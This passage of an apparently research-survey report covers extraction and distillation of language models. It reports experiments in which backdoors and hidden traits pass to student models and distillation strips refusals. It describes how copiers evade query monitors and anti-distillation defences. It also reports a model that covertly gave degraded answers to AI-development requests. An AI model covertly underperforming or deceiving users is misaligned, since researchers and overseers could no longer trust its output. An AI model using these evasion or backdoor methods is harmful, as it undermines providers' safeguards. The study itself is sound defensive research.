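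More queries sometimes made the copy worse. With 10,000 queries, the SeqKD student's fidelity fell by more than half, and the share of repeated four-word sequences in its replies rose from 12% to 46%. A provider therefore cannot tell how good a copy is from the number of queries alone.

Li, Zhang and Dong (2026) trained Qwen students on about 500 answers, with explanations, from GPT-4.1, a closed OpenAI model that also proposed topics for later questions. Their paper, *MapSteal*, reports the students' scores before and after this training. A 4-billion-parameter student rose from 56.60% to 62.27% on one medical test, from 62.14% to 66.69% on a second, and from 16.73% to 17.63% on a much harder third. It gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points on three cybersecurity tests. A weaker 2-billion-parameter student gained 9.5 points on the second medical test. These gains are useful for about 500 queries,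 but they fall well short of copying GPT-4.1.

None of these measurements depends on whether the teacher's owner permits distillation. Liu and colleagues call the teacher a "victim", but they used open-weight models and avoided commercial services. The same models would have given the same answers if a company had served them and forbidden distillation. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) says its method could give research labs and schools cheap, capable models, but could also spread unsafe behaviour from proprietary ones.

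A person can train a student model without being a customer of the teacher model's provider. Gudibande and colleagues collected their broad set of ChatGPT conversations from a website where users had shared them, a public research dataset and two Discord servers, and sent OpenAI no queries to build it. If OpenAI had examined its traffic, it would have found only the ordinary users who wrote the original prompts.

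### Whether safeguards pass to the student

The claim that distilled models endanger national security rests partly on the idea that a copy loses the teacher's safeguards, such as its training to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have found that copies lost these safeguards in some experiments and kept them in others.

Gudibande and colleagues found that the more ChatGPT conversations a student model trained on, the less toxic its output became on a standard set of provocative prompts, because it had learned to decline as ChatGPT did.

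Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, got the opposite result with the medical model Meditron-7B. They sent it 48,000 ordinary medical questions and used 25,000 of the answers to train a student built on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, at a total cost of about $12. On harmful requests about subjects such as self-harm and drug misuse, the student gave unsafe answers 86% of the time, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for LLaMA-3 before this training.

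The difference probably comes from the training data. Public ChatGPT conversations include refusals, while Jahan and Sun used only harmless questions, so their student had no refusals to learn from. But their student also became less safe than the model it started from, which missing refusals alone can't explain. Further training can weaken a model's refusals wherever the data comes from. Jahan and Sun did not train a second student on medical answers written by people, which would have shown whether distillation caused the decline. The teacher's own safeguards were also weak, since it gave unsafe answers to two-thirds of the harmful requests.

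*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared students of reasoning models with models trained only to follow instructions, and the results were mixed. On ordinary prompts, 20.3% of the students' output was toxic, against 17.7% for the other models. The students also agreed with stereotypes more often, 10.5% of the time against 4.9%. But they were better at protecting private information, and under one kind of attack they leaked it 49.7% of the time, against 96.5% for the other models.

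A developer can also pass on safeguards deliberately. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers adjusted a teacher so strongly towards safety that it refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. They then distilled its safety behaviour into students that refused harmless requests no more often than the original model had. A developer can therefore train a student to learn refusals from a teacher without copying its excessive ones. Someone copying a closed model for its skill in coding or mathematics has less reason to make this effort.

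### Hidden traits

Students can also pick up traits that are not visible in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told a teacher that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes came to prefer cats. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The 2025 researchers also found that the effect requires the student to start from the same base model as the teacher, which is usually impossible for someone copying a closed model.

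Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two hidden traits. They trained some teachers on questions from a difficult science benchmark called GPQA, including those in the final test. They gave other teachers a backdoor, meaning that the model behaved normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt and then refused to answer. The most effective trigger was a combination of common words such as "name" and "many", and with it the teachers refused at least 99% of the time. The researchers then trained students on either number sequences or replies to everyday instructions, using either the teacher's text alone or its full token probabilities. The results are averages over four students:

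| What the student trained on | Gain on GPQA, in points | Refusals when the trigger appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Number sequences, text only | 3.2 | 1.1% |
| Number sequences, token probabilities | 1.9 | 5.0% |
| Everyday replies, text only | 4.8 | 1.1% |
| Everyday replies, token probabilities | 4.8 | 57.5% |

The GPQA result for number sequences is weaker than it looks. As a check, Mansurov and colleagues trained one of the students on numbers from a teacher that had never seen the benchmark. It scored 28.3%, against 29.8% with the benchmark-trained teacher, a difference of three questions on a 198-question test. With everyday replies instead of numbers, the gap was ten questions. On a second science benchmark, the same student scored 56.3% after training on numbers from a teacher trained for that benchmark and 47.4% with numbers from the other teacher. This gap is much firmer evidence that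 something passed through the numbers.

A backdoored teacher in these experiments refuses prompts that contain a trigger. When no trigger is present, it writes much the same text as a normal teacher, so its text gives a student almost nothing to learn the backdoor from. Its full probabilities can still make refusal slightly more or less likely, and one student trained on them refused 85.5% of triggered prompts without having seen any examples of the backdoor. Hinton and colleagues' student similarly learned to recognise the digit 3 from its teacher's probabilities without being shown any 3s. A company that distils its own model with full access to the probabilities may therefore be more likely to pass on a planted behaviour than an outsider who can collect only text.

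## Experiments on recognising extraction from the queries

A provider can rarely identify an extractor from a single query, because extractors take their prompts from Wikipedia, public question sets and real conversations with chatbots. A pupil and someone building a training set can send identical requests to solve an algebra problem.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested two general detectors of unusual text on queries from four copying methods. They measured how often each detector rated a random extraction query as more unusual than a random innocent one; guessing would be right 50% of the time. DATE, a network that learns what normal text looks like, was right 49.5% of the time, and a detector that measures each query's distance from the centre of normal traffic was right 70.1% of the time. Researchers have therefore looked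 for evidence in groups of queries, at first from a single account and later from traffic that mixes many customers.

### One account at a time

In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on image classifiers. Attackers at the time had few pictures of their own, so they made new queries by altering earlier ones. In one attack, they made each new image by lightening or darkening the pixels of an old one by a tenth of the full range. Their detector measures how far each of a client's queries lies from the nearest earlier one. For unrelated pictures, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, but altered copies cluster at one short distance. The detector raises an alarm when the distances differ too much from this curve. It caught every extraction attack then known, with no false positives.

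In *SEAT*, Zhang, Chen and Wagner (2021) trained a network to recognise when one image is an altered version of another, and flagged accounts that sent too many similar pairs. SEAT flagged fewer than 0.05% of innocent accounts, and copiers who knew about it needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts to get past it.

PRADA and SEAT both relied on patterns specific to image attacks, and neither did better on text than picking users at random. When Liu, Guo and Dong ran PRADA's original procedure on text, it flagged 51.6% of innocent users and 49.0% of extractors. SEAT flagged 14.3% of innocent users and 15.0% of extractors.

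A provider that judges one account at a time will notice a copier in a hurry who uses a single account, because the copier must send queries at a high rate. But Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, point out that someone with hundreds of accounts can make each one behave like an ordinary user's. *FDINet* (2023) found that queries made by the same extraction strategy resemble one another, which offered a way to connect such accounts.

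### Testing a window of mixed traffic

The detector that Liu, Guo and Dong published in June 2026 tests a batch of 1,500 queries, called a traffic window, by comparing it with past queries that the provider believes are innocent. The batch may come from one customer or many, and the detector does not need a record of which account sent each query.

1. Turn every query into a list of numbers with a sentence encoder, a small language model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists.
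2. Draw 1,500 past innocent queries and measure how much the window as a whole differs from them, using a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).
3. Repeat this with 20 different innocent batches and average the results.
4. Flag the window if the average is above a threshold.

The statistic is built from pairs of queries. A function k gives each pair a similarity, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x₁ to xₘ are the innocent queries and y₁ to yₙ are the queries in the window, then

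MMD² = [1 / m(m−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1 / n(n−1)] Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2 / mn] Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

This is the average similarity among the innocent queries, plus the average similarity among the window's queries, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups.

Suppose the innocent batch has two queries, about a recipe and a train timetable, with a similarity of 0.2. The window has two algebra problems, with a similarity of 0.8 to each other and an average similarity of 0.1 to the innocent queries. The score is 0.2 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If the window held ordinary queries instead, all three averages would be about 0.2, and the score would be 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0. Either algebra problem would look harmless alone, but the score is high because the window's queries resemble each other more than they resemble normal traffic.

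To set the threshold, Liu, Guo and Dong computed the statistic for 1,000 pairs of innocent batches and took the value that 95% of the results fell below. They used no examples of extraction, so the provider does not have to guess how a copier will write prompts. A threshold set this way should flag about 5% of innocent windows, but it flagged only 0.3%, probably because averaging over 20 batches evens out the chance differences in any one comparison. With a single innocent batch per window, the rate was 5.3%.

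They tested the detector on fourteen pairings of extraction queries with innocent ones, mixed in different proportions. They also adapted older methods to judge whole windows. The table gives the percentage of windows each method flagged, averaged over the fourteen pairings.

| Method | Innocent windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction | 25% extraction | All extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
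| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Distance from the centre of normal traffic | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 100.0 |
| SEAT, adapted | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 100.0 |
| PRADA, adapted | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 77.8 |

A window with a 5% share contains 75 extraction queries and 1,425 innocent ones. The detector flagged 59.0% of such windows on average, but the rate varied widely. It flagged all of them when the queries came from Model Leeching, which uses a fixed template. It flagged only 4% when copiers sent Wikipedia text and the innocent traffic consisted of reading-comprehension questions, which are also based on Wikipedia. Detection was also much weaker with smaller windows. On five of the pairings, the detector caught 74.4% of windows at a 5% share when each held 1,500 queries, but 1.2% when each held 100.

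### What a flag is worth

When extraction is rare, even a false positive rate of 0.3% can make most flags wrong. Suppose a provider examines 100,000 windows, of which 100 contain 5% extraction traffic and the rest are innocent. The detector would catch about 59 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 300 of the others, so only about one in six flags would be right.

A higher detection rate would help only a little. Even if the detector caught all 100 windows that contained extraction, only a quarter of its flags would be correct. The provider would gain more by reducing the false positive rate, or by using other evidence to choose which traffic to test, so that a larger share of the tested windows contained extraction.

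The 0.3% figure may also underestimate false alarms in real traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong took their innocent test windows from the same datasets as the calibration queries, and most of those datasets were collections such as film reviews and news articles. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested the same statistic on a million real messages from ChatGPT users. Khilar set the threshold to give false alarms 1% of the time but got them 11.6% of the time, because what people ask changes from month to month. At that rate, the provider in the example would have about 11,600 false flags alongside the 59 correct ones, so only about one flag in 200 would be right.

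Khilar's own monitor handles these changes better. It compares each account's mix of topics with the previous four weeks' traffic and looks for accounts whose topics have shifted in the same direction. It then scores that group against the groups it found in past weeks without extraction. Khilar created artificial campaigns in which 50 accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week, or roughly 33 each. Methods that judged the accounts separately caught almost none of them.

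Khilar then fixed the design of the monitor and ran it once on 17 later weeks. When the campaign's queries came from a mathematics dataset, three versions of the monitor caught it in 86%, 97% and 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. But the campaign's accounts made up between 14% and 50% of the accounts in each test. At shares of 2.5% or below, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms, and 50 accounts among 100,000 would be a share of 0.05%.

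Khilar also derived a limit that no improvement to the monitor can remove. Suppose that in 10% of weeks some group of ordinary users behaves exactly as the campaign would, and that the provider will accept false alarms in 1% of weeks. The monitor can then raise an alarm in at most a tenth of the weeks when that group is active, because any more would push the total above 1%. Since the campaign looks the same as the group, the monitor can catch it in at most a tenth of weeks too. The general rule is that

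detection rate ≤ false alarm rate / share of weeks with an innocent look-alike

Unlike Karchmer's limit, this limit needs no unproven assumption, and it covers ordinary English prompts. How much it matters in practice depends on how often innocent queries look like extraction, which a provider can learn only from its own traffic.

### Copiers who try to avoid detection

Liu, Guo and Dong also tested copiers who choose less conspicuous queries. With a sentiment classifier as the teacher, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 78% with one selection method and to 70% with another. At shares of 10% or more, the detector still caught every window. The accuracy of the copiers' students also fell, from 76.4% to about 67%.

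Khilar found that hiding the queries reduces a student's gains by an amount that depends on what the student can already do. A student with 360 million parameters solved only 3.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before training, and another 10.4% after training on 3,000 questions and answers from a mathematics dataset. The best campaign that escaped every detector added only 4.4 points, or 18 more problems out of 400. Another student, with 500 million parameters, gained 9.8 points from 100 mathematics questions, and it gained as much when half of the prompts were ordinary chat messages. It could probably do the mathematics already and needed only to learn the format of the answers, which fits the 2023 imitation experiments. A copier with a capable student can therefore send few queries and hide them well. Khilar used answers from datasets and chat logs instead of a live teacher,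 so the exact figures may not apply to real extraction.

Every detector of this kind also depends on clean records of legitimate traffic. Liu, Guo and Dong tested what happens when those records already contain extraction queries. The table shows the percentage of windows the detector flagged.

| Extraction queries in the "innocent" records | Innocent windows | 5% extraction | 10% extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
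| 0% | 1.1 | 59.7 | 90.0 |
| 1% | 1.1 | 31.0 | 88.6 |
| 5% | 62.7 | 0.3 | 57.4 |
| 10% | 93.9 | 62.6 | 0.0 |

When 5% of the calibration records are extraction, a window that is also 5% extraction looks normal and a clean window looks odd, so the detector flags innocent customers and passes the copier. Khilar found the same weakness. If a campaign had been growing during the weeks used for calibration, the most robust version of the monitor caught it only 32% of the time, compared with 98% otherwise. To clean its records first, a provider would have to find the extraction in them, which is the problem it wanted the detector to solve.

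### Innocent customers who look like extractors

Many customers have good reasons to send many similar queries. Companies run the same benchmark on several models to choose between them, academics collect answers to study how a model behaves, and other people build datasets. A business may also run thousands of documents through one fixed prompt. The fixed template in Model Leeching was one of the easiest patterns for the MMD detector to find, so the detector might flag such a business too, but Liu, Guo and Dong did not test this.

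Khilar measured the effect on evaluators by simulating innocent groups that used three or ten accounts to run GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark. One version of the monitor flagged these groups in 79% to 80% of weeks, about as often as it flagged distillation campaigns built from mathematics questions. It flagged groups running MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects, in only 2% to 7% of weeks. The rates differ because few ordinary users ask mathematics questions, so a group that asks nothing else stands out.

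Khilar designed the monitor on the theory that distillation datasets could be recognised because they concentrate on one topic but contain few near-duplicate questions. The results contradicted this, because the monitor flagged campaigns of human-written questions more often (94%) than campaigns of model-generated questions (79%). Khilar concluded that it detects a shift in topic rather than extraction.

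Dai and Dong (2026), in *Let Them Steal*, found no false alarms among heavy legitimate users, including a medical student and someone sending benchmark questions. Their detector scores a query higher if it is at least eight tokens long, if it contains words such as "define" or "explain", and if it comes later in the session. With their published settings, if the provider assumes that an extractor will send 1,000 queries, a customer whose questions are all at least eight tokens long crosses the threshold after about 360 of them in one session, even if none contains such words. The finding of no false alarms can therefore hold only for customers with shorter sessions. Neither study covered large business customers or academics building datasets, and neither used a provider's own logs.

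A provider might do better by looking at the timing of queries instead of their content. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, used only the times at which requests started and their answers finished. If eight programs share 40 accounts, and each waits for one answer before sending its next request, at most eight requests are in progress at once. When one account goes quiet, another soon becomes busy, so the total number in progress stays unusually steady. Khilar measures this steadiness by dividing the variance of the total by the sum of the variances of the separate accounts. Forty independent customers would give a ratio of about 1, while eight programs that pick accounts at random and are each busy 80% of the time would give about 0.2.

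Timing helps once a provider has identified part of a group of accounts. Given a fifth of a group's accounts and 20 minutes of data, Khilar's method ranked another member above an unrelated account at least 92% of the time for several common ways of sharing work, and 100% of the time for a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts. Timing can show that one piece of software is running a group of accounts, but a legitimate company and someone copying a model may use the same software. Providers have their own detectors, with reported false positive rates below 0.1%, but have not published how they work.

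A provider could also slow down a suspected group at random times and check whether other accounts pick up its work. In Khilar's earlier simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work to accounts outside the group. But it also gave a positive result in 82% to 98% of runs for a legitimate team that switched accounts whenever one became slow. Khilar estimated that each detection would also slow down between 16 and 42 legitimate accounts.

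All these tests measure how far a set of queries, or their timing, departs from what the provider expects. They do not measure the customer's purpose or permission, so an agreement allowing the customer to train a student model on the answers would not change the score. The provider would have to check its own files for such an agreement, so Khilar recommends that a person review each alarm before the provider acts on it.

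## Experiments on altering the answers so that they train a student badly

A provider that cannot tell which customers are copying its model can still change the answers it sends. An anti-distillation defence alters a model's answers so that they stay useful to a reader but become poor training data. This is possible to some extent because a reader mostly wants a correct result, while a student model learns from every word that leads up to it. But readers often want the working too, so researchers measure how much each defence worsens both the student and the teacher's answers.

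### Sending less

The simplest defence is to withhold part of the model's output. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* that many providers now restrict token probabilities because of attacks like the one on the last layer. Restricting them does little against distillation from text. The BERT students described earlier lost less than one percentage point when they received only labels.

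Providers also hide reasoning traces. OpenAI gives users of its o-series models a summary instead, and Anthropic does the same for Claude 4. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models tested in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) all returned a summary together with the complete final answer. In *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), students trained on summaries from commercial models still gained significant skill, even though the researchers did not try to pick out the most useful examples.

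Removing the reasoning altogether is more drastic. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested this alongside eight other settings. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could already follow instructions, trained on answers to 10,000 prompts in mathematics, programming and general tasks. In three settings, another model paraphrased every answer, with increasing freedom. In three more, Jiang replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible wrong ones that the teacher had written on request. Of the last three settings, one removed the reasoning and the other two cut answers off at 512 or 1,024 tokens. The table shows the strongest setting of each kind.

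| Defence | Student's mathematics score | Student's programming score | Share of its own mathematics score that the teacher lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | none |
| Freest paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 7.9% |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 23.5% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13.0% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 83.9% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that did the student much harm, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that the student's coding held up because a program contains its own reasoning. Removing the reasoning also lowered the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%.

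That fall is odd, because Jiang removed the reasoning after the teacher had finished writing, so a correct final answer should have stayed correct. Removing it probably lost or garbled many of the answers, in which case the student was learning from broken examples and its drop to 31.4% overstates the effect of hiding the reasoning alone. The failure of the other defences is also less conclusive than it looks, because a student this capable may have had little left to learn from the teacher even without a defence.

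Jiang's explanation of why paraphrasing failed is nevertheless convincing. If a rewritten answer is still correct and contains the same information, a student can learn the same things from it. A defence that works must therefore remove information, introduce errors, or interfere with the student's learning in some more specific way.

### Choosing words that harm a student

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, tried the last option. Their method intervenes each time the teacher picks a token. The provider does not know what student a copier will train, so it uses an open model of its own as a stand-in, called the proxy student. It estimates, for every possible next token, whether training the proxy on that token would make the proxy worse at a chosen task such as school mathematics. Tokens that would do so become more likely:

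new probability of a token ∝ exp(log p / τ + λΔ)

Here p is the teacher's original probability for the token, τ is the temperature, Δ is the estimated harm to the proxy, and λ sets the strength of the defence. When λ is zero, the teacher generates text as usual.

Training the proxy separately on every token in the vocabulary would take far too long. Savani and colleagues instead keep two copies of the proxy. One is the original, and they have shifted the other's parameters a small step ε in the direction that makes it worse at the task. Then

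Δ = (log-probability under the worsened copy − log-probability under the original) / ε

If the worsened copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training on that token would push the proxy towards the worsened copy. The provider can make this comparison for the whole vocabulary by running both copies once.

Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the temperature is 1, and only the third token would harm the proxy, with λΔ = 1. The method multiplies 0.1 by e, which gives 0.27, then rescales the three numbers to add up to 1, which gives 0.51, 0.26 and 0.23. The teacher still usually picks one of the first two tokens, but it picks the harmful one more than twice as often as before. The effect accumulates over an answer of several hundred tokens.

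Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a 7-billion-parameter teacher, with a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the defence had to work on a student it was not built against. The student's accuracy fell below its score before distillation, while the teacher still got 70% of problems right. When they instead raised the teacher's temperature enough to do the same damage to the student, the teacher's accuracy fell to 20%. According to Libon and colleagues' summary, antidistillation sampling lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% when the teacher lost 20%.

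A 20% loss is a lot for paying customers to accept. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a relative loss of 10% would probably keep a provider from deploying the method. Libon and colleagues also found that the answers often contained repetitive passages, and Allouah and colleagues show a trace about a spaceship's speed that breaks down into repeating the word "raiding".

Allouah and colleagues propose a faster method that runs the teacher alongside a small proxy student and steers the output away from text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, which is presumably the text the proxy could learn most from. On GSM8K, the overhead was about 1.6 times the teacher's running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading earlier defence. A language model acting as judge also rated the new method's reasoning more highly than the earlier defence's.

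### Rewriting the reasoning

A provider can also have a second model rewrite the teacher's finished reasoning. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* tested this by instructing the second model to make the reasoning less useful for training while keeping it coherent and the final answer correct. The researchers then automated the search for good instructions. One model proposed instructions, the researchers scored each by how much it reduced the accuracy of a set of proxy students, and the model used the scores to propose better ones.

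The best instructions reduced students' accuracy by up to 61.3%, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or rose. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they were better at learning the corrupted reasoning. This trade-off looks much better than that of antidistillation sampling, but the teacher's accuracy counts only final answers. Allouah and colleagues found that the method could seriously reduce the quality of the teacher's reasoning traces. A pupil who asks how to solve an equation could get the right answer with poor working.

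### Planted knowledge and repeated answers

Dai and Dong's Knowledge Trap gives a suspected copier true but useless information rather than corrupted answers. For medicine, they prepared 1,500 concepts, such as the long-abandoned theory of humours, and linked each one to three others. Once the detector described earlier flags a session, the provider adds a sentence mentioning one of these concepts to its replies. Some copying software chooses its next questions from the names in the last answer, so it asks about the concept, and the reply points it to the concepts linked to it.

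In one run of 200 queries, more than 90% of the queries the copier sent after being detected were about planted concepts. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher and 500 queries, the student's agreement with the teacher across five tests in medicine, finance and law fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. The drop was largest for copiers who chose their questions based on earlier answers. It was close to zero for copiers with a fixed list of questions, and only 1.1 points when a copier spread the queries over 20 sessions.

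Dai and Dong flagged none of 8,242 innocent benchmark questions at their chosen threshold. A lower threshold flagged 4.2%, and long sessions would be wrongly flagged more often. At worst, a wrongly suspected customer would see an irrelevant remark at the end of a correct answer.

Diao and colleagues control the randomness of the answers rather than editing their text. A language model's answer depends on the question and on a stream of random numbers. Under their method, the provider derives those numbers from the meaning of the question and from how many times the account has asked something similar. A single customer notices nothing, because the answers follow the model's usual distribution and repeated questions still get independent replies. But if 50 accounts each ask the same question for the first time, they all get the same answer.

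Diao and colleagues prove the effect of shared randomness in the simplest case, where there are no prompts and K accounts each collect T samples. The error from limited training data normally shrinks in proportion to 1/√(KT). With shared randomness it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√T, so 50 accounts are no better than one, and the error is about seven times larger than normal. Students in their experiments also did worse on mathematics and programming.

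The method works on accounts that ask similar questions, so a copier who gave each account different questions should lose much less. It can also affect honest customers. If ten colleagues asked the same question from separate accounts, hoping for ten independent attempts, they would get the same attempt ten times.

### How the assumed attacker changes the verdict

Most tests of these defences assume a copier who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Allouah and colleagues model a more active copier, using a game. The provider chooses a released model R, which may differ from its real teacher T only by a limited amount ε. The copier then chooses a training mixture S from R's answers, and S may differ from R only by a limited amount ρ, because the copier can select among answers but cannot invent them. If v is how useful an answer is for training, the provider is trying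 to achieve

min over R within ε of T, max over S within ρ of R, of the average of v

If the provider treats v, an answer's usefulness to the student, as fixed, its best choice is to scale each answer's probability by e^(−λv), which reduces the most instructive answers the most. Antidistillation sampling approximates this, measuring usefulness by the effect on the proxy student.

A copier can best counter altered answers by favouring the most instructive ones that remain. Allouah and colleagues found that students trained this way were about 50% more accurate than students trained with equal weight on every answer. If a standard test showed that a defence had held a student to 30% accuracy, a student trained more selectively might reach about 45%. These copiers sent no additional queries, so Allouah and colleagues regard the result as a minimum. Selective training also narrowed the advantage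 of resource-intensive defences over lighter ones.

In June 2026, Libon and colleagues at ETH Zurich proposed that every claim about a defence should specify the attacker's query budget, data budget and interface profile. The query budget is the total number of requests the attacker can send, and the data budget is the number of distinct prompts they have. The interface profile covers what a customer can send besides a prompt, what the provider does to the answer before returning it, and whether the provider returns anything more than text.

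Good prompts are hard to find, but repeating one costs only the price of a query. Someone with 5,000 prompts and a budget of 20,000 queries can ask each prompt four times. Researchers usually treat the number of prompts and the number of queries as a single number.

To show that these choices matter, Libon and colleagues reran the test of antidistillation sampling with the original models and the same 5,231 mathematics problems. They looked only at settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. They changed the attacker in three ways:

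- When the copier tidied up the collected answers before training, without sending a single extra query, the student recovered much of the lost accuracy.
- With at least twice as many queries as prompts, the student recovered almost completely at the three mildest settings.
- When the interface also offered one additional input feature, which some providers offer and Anthropic has removed from its newer models, the student gained about another five points. With enough queries it recovered almost completely at every setting.

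The same defence therefore lowered the student's accuracy by about 40% under one set of assumptions and by only a few per cent under another. A provider that read only the first result might think it was protected, and Libon and colleagues worry that lawyers and policymakers would rely on that result too.

They also argue that the more a defence harms honest customers, the more queries a fair test must give the copier. A defence that damages answers forces honest customers to ask again when they get a wrong one, and the copier should be allowed at least as many attempts as an honest customer needs. With the query budget set this way, the student recovered almost completely at the stronger settings too.

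Javaheri and colleagues found that defences that look effective immediately after distillation, including the summaries that commercial models return, can fail once the student gets the further training that a serious competitor would give it anyway. Removing more detail would hurt honest customers, such as researchers who need every step of a proof.

These defences do force a copier to send more queries and, as with withheld probabilities, this may make the copying easier to detect. Altering the answers may be more useful as an aid to detection than as a barrier on its own.

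### What providers have deployed

Summarised reasoning is publicly documented, but there is less evidence for more aggressive measures. Libon and colleagues, citing a blog post about the leak from March 2026, report that leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, revealed two measures. One summarises what the model writes between its uses of tools. The other silently adds fabricated tool definitions, which are descriptions of programs the model can call, to the model's instructions in some sessions. A student trained on recordings of those sessions would presumably learn about tools that do not exist. The leaked code can establish that Anthropic built this feature, but not how often it ran or whether it hindered anyone.

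Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. That would be a far larger effect than most of the experiments above suggest. However, the figure measures the data collected, not the quality of the resulting students, and Anthropic can count only the harvesting it recognises.

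### Altering answers in secret

Altered answers are worse for everybody, so a provider may prefer to send them only to accounts it suspects. Diao and colleagues describe earlier systems that work this way, including one that starts to distort the model's output once an account's queries pass a threshold. US security agencies have also recommended altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

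The argument for altering answers secretly is that a blocked copier knows immediately that the provider has noticed and can open another account, while one who unknowingly receives bad data may spend weeks training on it. Secrecy also protects the defence, because the copiers who recovered lost accuracy in the experiments did so by adapting, and a copier who suspects nothing has no reason to adapt. For the same reason, the changes in the trace rewriting experiments had to be hard to notice.

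But altering answers can also harm customers whom the provider wrongly suspects. In the earlier example of a detector watching mixed traffic, only about one flagged window in six contained copying, and only 5% of the queries in those windows came from the copier. If the provider altered every answer in the flagged windows, fewer than one altered answer in a hundred would go to a copier. A real provider would presumably narrow its suspicions first, but the remaining suspects would include the customers who most resemble copiers, such as the benchmark groups that Khilar's monitor flagged. Evaluators who unknowingly received degraded answers would publish wrong scores, which would mislead others about what the model can do. People who buy access through a reseller could also be harmed if copiers use the same reseller.

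Wrong answers may also hurt innocent customers more than copiers. A copier who trains on mathematics or programming problems often has the solutions or can run the code, and Jiang points out that such a copier could discard the wrong answers. A customer who asks a medical or legal question usually doesn't know the answer. A refusal would harm that customer less, because they would know to look elsewhere and could complain.

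Customers can seldom tell for themselves whether a provider has altered their answers. In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three problems, including a decision on 4 March to lower the default amount of reasoning, which it reversed on 7 April. It added, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Users were right that something had changed, but they could not have known whether the cause was a fault, a decision to save time or a penalty.

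Two months later, Anthropic dropped a policy under which its new model, Claude Fable 5, had covertly given worse answers to some requests, as Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. Work on developing advanced AI triggered those answers, not suspected distillation. But in both cases the objection is that a researcher who does not know the answers have been made worse will draw false conclusions from them.

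A provider could compromise by announcing that it sometimes alters answers to suspected accounts, without naming the accounts. Copiers would learn little, since most probably assume this already, and a hospital or a benchmark team could consider the risk before relying on the model. Customers still could not tell an ordinary mistake from a deliberate one.

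## Tests of whether one model was trained on another's answers

A provider that failed to stop someone from copying its model may still be able to examine the student model afterwards. A provenance test questions a trained model and checks its answers for traces of a particular teacher. Some tests look for a signal that the provider planted in the teacher's text, while others rely on the resemblance that distillation produces by itself.

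### Watermarks that pass to the student

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's output. In one common kind, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" at each step, say half of the vocabulary, and the model adds a small bonus to the scores of green tokens. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can detect it by counting green tokens, which make up about half of ordinary text and a larger share of watermarked text.

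A student model trained on watermarked text can keep a trace of the watermark, which makes the text "radioactive". *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) credits Sander and colleagues with showing this in 2024. It also reports that Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released since August 2026, so a student of those models may carry such a trace.

Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, turn the inherited bias into a formal test. The provider gives the suspect n passages with different endings and measures how often the next token is green. With an open-weight suspect it can compute the probabilities directly, and otherwise it samples one token per passage. If the green list covers a fraction γ of the vocabulary and the suspect's choices have nothing to do with the key, the measured share g should be close to γ. The p-value is

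p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

Suppose γ is 0.5 and the suspect picks green tokens 52% of the time. With 1,000 passages p is 0.45, which is not significant. With 10,000 passages p is 0.0003. A faint bias can therefore become strong evidence if the provider can ask enough questions.

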